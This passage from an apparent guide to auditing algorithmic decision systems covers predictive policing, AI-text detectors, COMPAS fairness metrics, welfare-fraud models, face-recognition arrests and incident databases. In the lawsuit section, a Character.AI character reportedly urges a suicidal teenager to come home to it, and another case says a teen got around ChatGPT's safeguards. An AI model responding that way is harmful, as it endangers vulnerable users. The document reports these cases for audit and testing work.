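Geolitica, formerly PredPol, sold software that marked small areas on a map where it predicted crime during a particular police shift. In 2023 the news organisation The Markup compared 23,631 of the software's 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes later reported there. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type in the predicted area and shift, a success rate below 0.5%.

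That figure can't be interpreted without knowing how often randomly chosen blocks would have matched. Burglary is so rare in any one block during any one shift that their rate might have been far lower. The software was eight times better than chance if that rate was 0.05%, but hardly better than chance if it was 0.4%. Patrols might also have prevented some of the predicted crimes, although a Plainfield police captain told The Markup that the force had rarely used the predictions. Even if the predictions were much better than chance, following them would have sent officers to the wrong place more than 99% of the time, so they had little practical value in Plainfield.

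The company's best evidence was a field experiment in Los Angeles, published in 2015 and co-written by two of its founders. On randomly chosen days, police patrolled areas picked either by the algorithm or by human crime analysts. The algorithm predicted up to about twice as much crime as the analysts did, and the researchers estimated that patrols based on it reduced crime by 7.4%. This design was stronger than The Markup's because it had a comparison group and officers acted on the predictions. But some of the researchers had a financial interest in the outcome, and Los Angeles had far more crime than Plainfield. Both results can be right, but Plainfield had little reason to expect results like those in Los Angeles.

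### Detectors of AI-written text

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, undergraduates in Norway built the model behind it and published it for anyone to use. They trained it on research paper abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold the tool mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing, and claimed it also recognised text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

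| Test by the model's developers | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on other text, human and AI-written | 74.5% |
| Share of other AI-written text detected | 53.2% |

Workado had done no tests of its own and took the 98.3% from the students' results. The number was correct for research abstracts, but the company advertised it for other kinds of text.

Announcing the case in April 2025, an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". That exaggerates the failure, because 53.2% is the share of AI-written text the tool caught, not its overall accuracy. If both results for other text came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the tool wrongly flagged only about 4% of the human texts, whereas a coin would have flagged half. A teacher using the tool would then have missed almost half of AI-written essays but accused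 relatively few honest students. Workado could not be reached for comment, according to Law360's *FTC Requires Co. To Cease Inaccurate AI Detection Claims* (2025). The final order requires the company to have reliable evidence for any accuracy it advertises.

Other detectors have done much better. In 2025 Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested several and found that one, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. A buyer still needs results for current AI models and for the kind of writing she wants to check.

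### A product that passed

In a Swedish trial of breast screening, an AI product did well under conditions close to ordinary use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray. In the AI group, software scored each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk X-rays and two read the others. HealthDay (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups.

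| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Randomisation made the groups alike, so differences in age or family history are unlikely to explain the result. Radiologists used the software in a working screening programme, and the trial compared this with the care that women would otherwise have received. The researchers also followed the women after screening, so they could still count a cancer that both the software and the radiologists had missed if a doctor diagnosed it later. The Epic studies, by contrast, usually counted a case only if clinicians had already recognised and treated it. The Swedish Cancer Society and other public or charitable funders paid for the trial, according to The ASCO Post.

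The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support did not lead to more cancers between screenings. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also lists a 12% reduction in these cancers among its main findings, but the difference, 82 cancers with AI support against 93 without, could easily be due to chance. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant.

Higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily improve health. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The next screening would probably have found many of the others, and earlier treatment may help those women. A few might never have caused illness, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. The trial has not shown whether AI support reduces deaths from breast cancer, and it tested one product in one part of Sweden. It is still much stronger evidence than an AUC calculated from old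 records, and it justifies trying the product in similar programmes.

### Failure and bias

A product can be ineffective without being biased. A sepsis alarm that went off at random for 20% of patients would have a 20% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate for men and women, and for Black and White patients. It would be useless to all of them, but it would pass any test that compares error rates between groups.

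In a milder case, Wong and colleagues found that the performance of Epic's revised model showed no marked differences by race or sex beyond those expected from differences in sepsis rates, but most of its alerts were wrong. Age made a larger difference at the Boston-area hospitals, where the model flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with less than 1% of those under 34.

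A product can also work well on average and still be biased, as Gender Shades found with software that classifies faces. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University gave seven AI-text detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of them as AI-written, but they were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren.

A product that is equally accurate for every group can still do most of its harm to one group if the customer uses it mainly on that group. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal organisation, found that Chicago had installed ShotSpotter in the 12 police districts with the highest shares of Black and Latino residents. Even if the microphones were equally accurate everywhere, nearly all false alerts would have sent armed officers into those districts.

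## Analysing the records and code of systems that decide about people

A court or welfare office that uses software to score people for risk usually keeps the scores, and often keeps records of what those people did next. A researcher with both can count how often the scores were wrong, and for whom. Invented test cases can't show this because invented people have no later behaviour to check the scores against. Some researchers also obtain the model itself, which lets them see what it learned from.

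Authorities rarely hand over this material. To study welfare-fraud models, Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, and its partners sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Only one city, Rotterdam, gave them a working model.

### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS, sold by the US company Northpointe, scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida uses it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the newsroom tested the scores in 2016.

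Florida has strong open-records laws, and the county sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. When they checked 400 cases, they found errors in 3.75%. They counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates.

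The table covers the Black and White defendants whom the reporters could follow for two years. "Flagged" means a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
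| Sensitivity | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as White defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of White defendants low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

Northpointe published a 37-page critique. In *Response to ProPublica*, issued under its newer name, equivant, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It mainly argued that a flag meant nearly the same thing for both races, since about 60% of flagged defendants in each group reoffended. Three other researchers, Anthony Flores, Christopher Lowenkamp and Kristin Bechtel, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the scores predicted differently by race, according to CJI, the institute where Bechtel worked.

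Northpointe also objected that the reporters had counted medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that counting only high scores widened the gap: Black defendants who did not reoffend were then three times as likely to be flagged as White defendants who did not reoffend. The reporters' choice was reasonable because Northpointe's user guide said that medium and high scores both attract more interest from supervision agencies.

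### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe compared positive predictive values, and ProPublica compared false positive rates. A short calculation links the two measures, using the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends.

1. The tool correctly flags a share of the whole group equal to p × sensitivity.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three correct ones.
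3. All the wrong flags fall on the people who don't reoffend, who make up 1 − p of the group.

Dividing the wrong flags by the people they fall on gives the formula that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the dispute:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 60% and a sensitivity of 70% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B does.

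| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 233 | 140 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct. Yet a person who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A. Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool issues more flags there, including more wrong ones, and these are spread over fewer people who would never reoffend.

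In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Because these base rates differ, no imperfect tool could have had the same positive predictive value, sensitivity and false positive rate for both groups.

The formula doesn't show that the particular gap in COMPAS was unavoidable. A tool could bring group A's false positive rate down to 20% and keep its positive predictive value at 60%, but it would then detect only 30% of the reoffenders in group A instead of 70%. Some imbalance has to remain, and the people who set the cutoffs have some control over which measures it affects.

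The formula also takes as given the base rates, which were calculated from arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, part of the 12-point difference reflects policing. Neither side can detect this from its calculation, because both counted arrests.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a flaw in the data as well. The reporters had applied their two-year limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the dataset. This inflated the base rates and positive predictive values. It had little effect on the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend, so the main finding still holds.

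#### The choice this leaves

Which measure matters more depends on what a flag does to a person. Chouldechova's paper considers a simple policy under which flagged defendants get a longer penalty. Suppose a flag adds 60 days in jail. With the false positive rates from Broward County, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about 13 days more on average than White defendants who would not have reoffended:

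60 × (0.449 − 0.235) ≈ 13.

If a flag instead leads to addiction treatment or help finding work, a wrong flag does much less harm, and the people the tool misses have more reason to complain.

A county could set a different cutoff for each race to equalise the false positive rates. A flag would then mean something different for each race, and the county would be openly treating defendants differently by race. It could keep a single cutoff and accept the gap, or make a flag less harmful, for instance by using it to offer support but never to justify detention. It could also stop using the scores. Statistics can show how many people each option would harm, but Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Where a flag can keep someone in jail, there is a good case for giving most weight to the false positive rate, because people who are wrongly flagged lose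 their freedom for crimes they would not have committed. Someone more worried about future victims could reasonably prioritise sensitivity.

#### What the records left open

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than White defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and later arrests. That suggests a bias beyond the effect of base rates, but the result depends on how the analysis adjusts for age, the strongest predictor of a high score.

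*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* used public data to infer parts of the secret COMPAS formula. Its analysis contradicts some of the newsroom's claims about what the formula contains. It suggests that the score does not necessarily depend on race once age is handled differently, and that many scores may be miscalculated. Researchers could count the errors from records of scores and arrests, but they would need the formula to settle what caused them.

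### A health algorithm that predicted spending

Researchers who studied a hospital algorithm had the information that was missing for COMPAS. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, the data that went into the scores, the patients' later health and costs, and a description of what the algorithm was trained to predict.

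The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The problem was that the algorithm's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be. It did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But health care costs averaged $1,801 a year less for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues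 suggest reasons for the lower spending, such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

Tests of outputs alone could easily have missed this. A paired test that changed only the patient's race would have found no difference, because race was not an input. A comparison of scores with later costs would have made the algorithm look fair. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with medical records, and they could explain it because they knew what the algorithm predicted.

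#### The size of the correction

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. These swaps raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is a measure of the bias more than a forecast of what better software would achieve, because the swaps used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and an algorithm can only predict those. The researchers also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses.

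Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores. This is a reason to be cautious when an authority defends a biased score by saying that staff review it.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version.

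*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the hospital case and argues that when a model is trained to predict a poor stand-in, extra inputs can make it worse at predicting what matters. For example, a defendant's neighbourhood may improve predictions of arrest, because police patrol some areas more heavily, but make predictions of actual crime less accurate.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

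From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some investigations included home visits, and hundreds of people lost their benefits, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*.

*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they obtained the system. The city first released its evaluations of the model, the code that built it and a list of its 315 inputs. It handed over the model itself after a year of negotiations. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent summary charts instead. The file that displayed the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes. According to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government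 Algorithms* (2023), six years passed between the model's introduction and a full public account of it.

Rotterdam asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists consulted privacy experts and lawyers, restricted access to the file and decided to keep it until publication. This fits the definition of good faith, since they had not broken into anything and took steps to protect the people in the data. Still, someone who knew a recipient well might recognise that person from 315 details, even without a name.

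To isolate the effect of a characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the whole dataset. For example, they listed everybody as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other. They then ran both copies through the model, which amounted to a paired test on thousands of real records. They also changed several characteristics at once.

| Comparison | Relative chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 1.25 times |
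| Poor Dutch compared with good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mother with money problems compared with a man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother compared with a single Dutch man | More than 5 times |

Anyone able to submit invented recipients to the model could have measured these gaps. The files also showed that the scores were based on poor evidence. Age was the most important input, and younger people got higher scores, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880. Around half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had checked at random. The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The code also contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed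 that it had not used the script.

The journalists never obtained the results of the investigations into the people in the data, so they couldn't calculate a false positive rate for any group. They could show that the model flagged migrant mothers more often, but not whether those flags were wrong more often. The COMPAS reporters, by contrast, had data on outcomes but no access to the model.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a broken rule 21% of the time, the model's success rate would be about 32%, so roughly two in three investigations would have found nothing. That is a small gain for a system that sent investigators into people's homes, though the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell was a little harsh in calling the model "essentially random guessing".

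The city accepted the findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. It agreed that Dutch-language ability was an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background, but pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. It declined to share details of the replacement it was developing.

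GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes how Amnesty International used internal documents to study Danish benefit-fraud models. The documents showed that some of the models used "foreign affiliation" as an input. Such documents are enough to raise a question of discrimination, but measuring the effect on people requires access to the model or its results.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

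Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems when it developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The model used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city complied immediately.

Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run. The city returned the totals, which the journalists had to trust. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

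The totals show how the choice of measure can change the verdict on a single model. These are the results for Amsterdam's first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. As with COMPAS, the base rates differed. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. City staff made those judgements, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

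Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among applicants whom caseworkers had thought worth investigating, the city gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western applicants. It did the reverse for applicants who had raised no concern.

On the test data, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, also grew substantially.

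In summer 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. An employee checked each flag, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The city had hoped for fewer investigations and a higher success rate, but investigations increased and the success rate barely changed. In late November it announced that it was shelving the project.

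The cutoff for flagging was probably too low. More than half the past cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher cutoff would have meant fewer investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for why the bias reversed. The model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city also couldn't compare the two on the same applications.

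Someone testing only the final model could have found the bias against Dutch applicants and women, but would not have known that it followed an attempt to correct the opposite bias. Ending the project didn't make the process fair, because the caseworkers' screening before the pilot had led to unjustified investigations of women more often than of men.

### Sweden's benefit agency

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming an allowance for time off with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports first asked about the agency's fraud predictions in October 2021. The agency rejected that request and nearly all of the dozens that followed over the next three years, and the journalists went to court twice.

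They eventually got the dataset from the authority that supervises the agency, after the agency itself had refused to release it. It covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017 and included the result of each investigation. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The random group made the data much more useful. Suppose a model flags twice as many women as men, and 70% of the people flagged in each group have made no mistake. The model is wrong equally often about the women and men it flags, but twice as many blameless women as men face an investigation. Random checks show how common mistakes are among all women and all men, including people the model would have ignored, and so whether the extra flags are justified.

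The analysis, published with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* in November 2024, found that the model disproportionately and wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The journalists couldn't check combinations such as women with foreign backgrounds, because each version of the dataset was broken down by only one characteristic. The data were also seven years old when the analysis was published, though the agency could have addressed this by releasing newer figures.

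The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The agency replied on 5 September, according to *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, the IMY decision that closed the case. Computer Weekly reports that the agency suspended the model after IMY intervened. IMY closed the case without deciding whether the agency had used the model lawfully.

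## Case reports and collections of incidents

A case report traces how one output from an AI system harmed a person and identifies everyone who relied on that output. Records like those from Broward County can show how often a score was wrong, but they rarely show how a detective or caseworker used it. Lawsuits can uncover warrant applications, emails and chat logs that show how it was used.

A researcher can use those documents to separate the system's error from people's failure to check it. This matters because a more accurate algorithm won't help if nobody checks its mistakes. But many details come from one side's complaint and remain allegations unless the other side admits them or a court finds them true.

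### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. It was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States after a face recognition match. State police had compared a blurry still from the shop's security video with about 49 million photographs, and the software returned Williams's old driving licence photo. A detective then put his picture in a photo line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the thief only on the same video. She chose Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, prosecutors later dropped the case, and Detroit paid him $300,000 in a 2024 settlement.

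Tests of face recognition help explain the match, since a search of millions of photographs can return strangers even when the algorithm's error rate is very low. The line-up that seemed to confirm the match wasn't independent evidence. The software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who knew only the video was likely to pick him too.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, which she says she had never visited. This sequence comes from her complaint, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), and from the police statements in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026):

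1. Security cameras filmed a woman who used a fake ID in thefts from banks around Fargo.
2. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on the fake ID through their face recognition software, which returned a picture of Lipps from social media.
3. They shared the lead with Fargo detectives, but brought no charges in their own case because they lacked evidence.
4. The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the security-camera photos.
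5. A Fargo detective requested a warrant, and police arrested Lipps in July 2025.
6. Lipps and her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee, and prosecutors dropped the charges. She left jail on Christmas Eve.

The software may not have made an error. Fargo's police chief pointed out that the person carrying a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it. If the thief used a photo of Lipps, the match was correct, and even a perfect algorithm would have led police to her. The mistake was to assume that the ID showed the thief's face. Lipps says that she and the woman in the security footage differed in build, facial features and tattoos, which a detective could have checked by comparing photographs.

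Responsibility for the long detention is harder to assign. The West Fargo police chief said a match is only a tool and the agency receiving it must investigate, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Prosecutors and a judge also accepted that there was probable cause, FindLaw notes, and Lipps contested her extradition. Her own complaint attributes part of her time in a Tennessee jail to alleged, unrelated probation violations. But six Fargo detectives received an email about her arrest in July, nearly five months before the police say they learned of it, according to Kramer, in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*.

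Lipps sued Fargo and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* now limits face recognition to developing leads. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud, alleges that the department there already had a similar policy and that a detective relied on a match anyway. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

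Police can also withhold contrary evidence. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that an officer in Florida omitted several facts from a warrant application for a man named Dillon. A licence-plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. He also lived in Fort Myers, too far away to be a "regular" at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. If these allegations are true, the magistrate could not have corrected the error because the officer had left out the evidence against it.

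### False fraud accusations in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a computer system that compared benefit claims with employers' records. Using it, the agency could accuse claimants of fraud without any employee reviewing the case. One of the system's methods spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for seven weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the other six weeks of the quarter. She truthfully reports that she earned nothing in those six weeks. Her employer reports $7,000 for the quarter, and averaging turns this into

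$7,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $538 a week.

She now appears to have hidden $538 in every week she claimed. The system sent people like her a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from their wages and tax refunds.

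In 2017 the agency finished reviewing fraud findings from the system's first two years.

| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was lower when staff were involved, which suggests that they caught some mistakes, though they may also have handled easier cases. But 44% of the findings involving staff were still wrong, so their involvement did not guarantee a careful check.

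MiDAS did the arithmetic correctly, unlike a face recognition algorithm that confuses two people. But officials had given it a rule that assumed steady earnings and treated people who didn't respond as guilty, then removed the staff who might have noticed the results. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused. Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by spreading annual income evenly across two-week periods.

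### A death and a lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to her complaint, one character had acted as his romantic partner and had discussed suicide with him. Shortly before he died, he told it he could come home to it right away, and it urged him to.

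Taken alone, that reply is an affectionate line in a role-play, but what he had written earlier made it dangerous. The system apparently missed this connection. In the police case, a detective could have checked the match. Here, no employee was reading the conversation and his parents didn't know about the relationship, so any protection had to come from the product itself.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. It also said the user had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the output as speech. Garcia, Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

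The causation dispute is clearer in a suit against OpenAI over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but the company did not intervene. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got around its safeguards, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. All of these claims could be true. A chat log can prove what the chatbot wrote, and in this case that the company had warnings, but it can't show what Raine would have done without the chatbot.

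### Incident databases and what companies disclose

Several public databases collect cases like these. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined three of them and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. They checked whether the companies involved had warned investors about that kind of harm. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important.

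Claude Opus 5.5 coded each incident from its database record and the linked articles, following written rules. It recorded the type of risk (one of 24), who suffered the harm, where the harm arose, and which organisation provided or deployed the system. It had to support every label with a quotation. On 100 incidents that a person also coded, agreement between the model and the person, corrected for chance, was 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The model coded passages from companies' filings by the same rules, so the researchers could match incidents to warnings.

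Of the 9,001 incidents, 1,901 involved a company with suitable filings before and after the incident. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. This share varied greatly with the kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Type of risk not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| System errors, breakdowns and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Discrimination or toxic content affecting groups, before 2024 | 141 | 85% |
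| The same, since 2024 | 62 | 3% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and other harm to society | 169 | 98% |

Companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Snap, also rarely disclosed the risk of unsafe use of their chatbots, although Tesla did warn about unsafe use of its driver-assistance features.

Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Victims of discrimination can sue, but few people can sue over damage to public debate. This explanation fits the pattern, though the researchers had no data on what the incidents cost. Leaving out a harm isn't necessarily illegal, since the companies' duty is to inform investors.

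The figure of one half depends on how closely a warning has to match an incident. With seven broad categories of risk instead of 24, the undisclosed share falls to 42%, and it falls to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts. Even the stricter matching favors companies, because a general sentence about AI can count as disclosure. The improvement on discrimination since 2024 may therefore be due more to broader warnings than to greater openness about particular incidents. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves.

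None of this measures how often AI harms people. The databases depend heavily on news coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The comparison with SEC filings also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. It leaves out errors by police forces and benefit offices too, unless a registered company was also involved.

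Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't show how common they are without a count of users or uses. If one chatbot has 20 reported injuries among a billion users and another has five among 50 million, the first has four times as many injuries but the second has five times as many per user. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, there are "over a dozen" known wrongful arrests in the US after face recognition, but there is no national count of arrests after a match. The known cases also over-represent people who could prove their innocence. Lipps had bank records, but someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail might never appear on the list.

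### Harms that testers had not considered

People who are likely to suffer a harm may think of tests that others overlook. In *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer participants at an AI conference split into four groups, each examining one case: a therapy chatbot for queer youth, a chatbot funded by personalised advertising, a filter for sexual images, and the work of labelling hateful content to train content filters.

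Each group spent 30 minutes on a worksheet. Participants looked for four kinds of harm: what the system produces, what behaviour it enables, whom it connects or separates, and what terms it imposes on people. They also traced each harm through the system's development, from the decision to build it to its evaluation.

Some of the results would be hard to find by measuring error rates. Participants worried that a therapy chatbot could learn to treat queer identity as an illness if it was trained on the records of therapists who did. They noted that someone who tells a chatbot about coming out might then see advertisements for conversion therapy. They also pointed out that a queer worker who labels hateful content in a country that criminalises homosexuality may be unable to explain her distress to anyone without risking her safety. They saw benefits too, since a chatbot may be the only safe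 place for some young people to ask for help.

These are hypotheses about types of system, not findings about real products. Pranav and colleagues did not run a conventional audit for comparison, and they acknowledge they can't show that their method finds harms technical audits miss. The participants had professional backgrounds in AI, so they may have noticed different problems than other queer users would. All four groups traced harms to early decisions about a system's purpose and data, but the worksheet had asked them about those stages.

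The workshop still helps testers decide what to test, and it takes few resources. A tester could check the concern about advertising with paired accounts, only one of which mentions coming out. She could check the image filter by submitting photographs of drag performers and of other performers in equally revealing clothes, then comparing how many of each it removes.

### Turning a case into a controlled test

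A documented case gives a tester a specific failure to reproduce. Knowing how MiDAS failed, for example, an auditor can test any fraud-detection system with invented claimants whose correct benefits she has already worked out, including some who worked for only part of a quarter. If the system accuses the part-quarter workers but not claimants with steady earnings, she has found the averaging error before it affects real claimants.

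A tester could base a paired test on the Setzer case by writing two long role-plays that end with the same message about coming home, with the user mentioning suicide early in only one of them. She would run each many times and have clinicians rate the replies. If the chatbot responds in the same affectionate way to both, it is failing to use the earlier warning. The test would complement the persona tests on self-harm by showing how often this failure occurs under those conditions and whether a new version corrects it, though it would not show what caused the boy's death.

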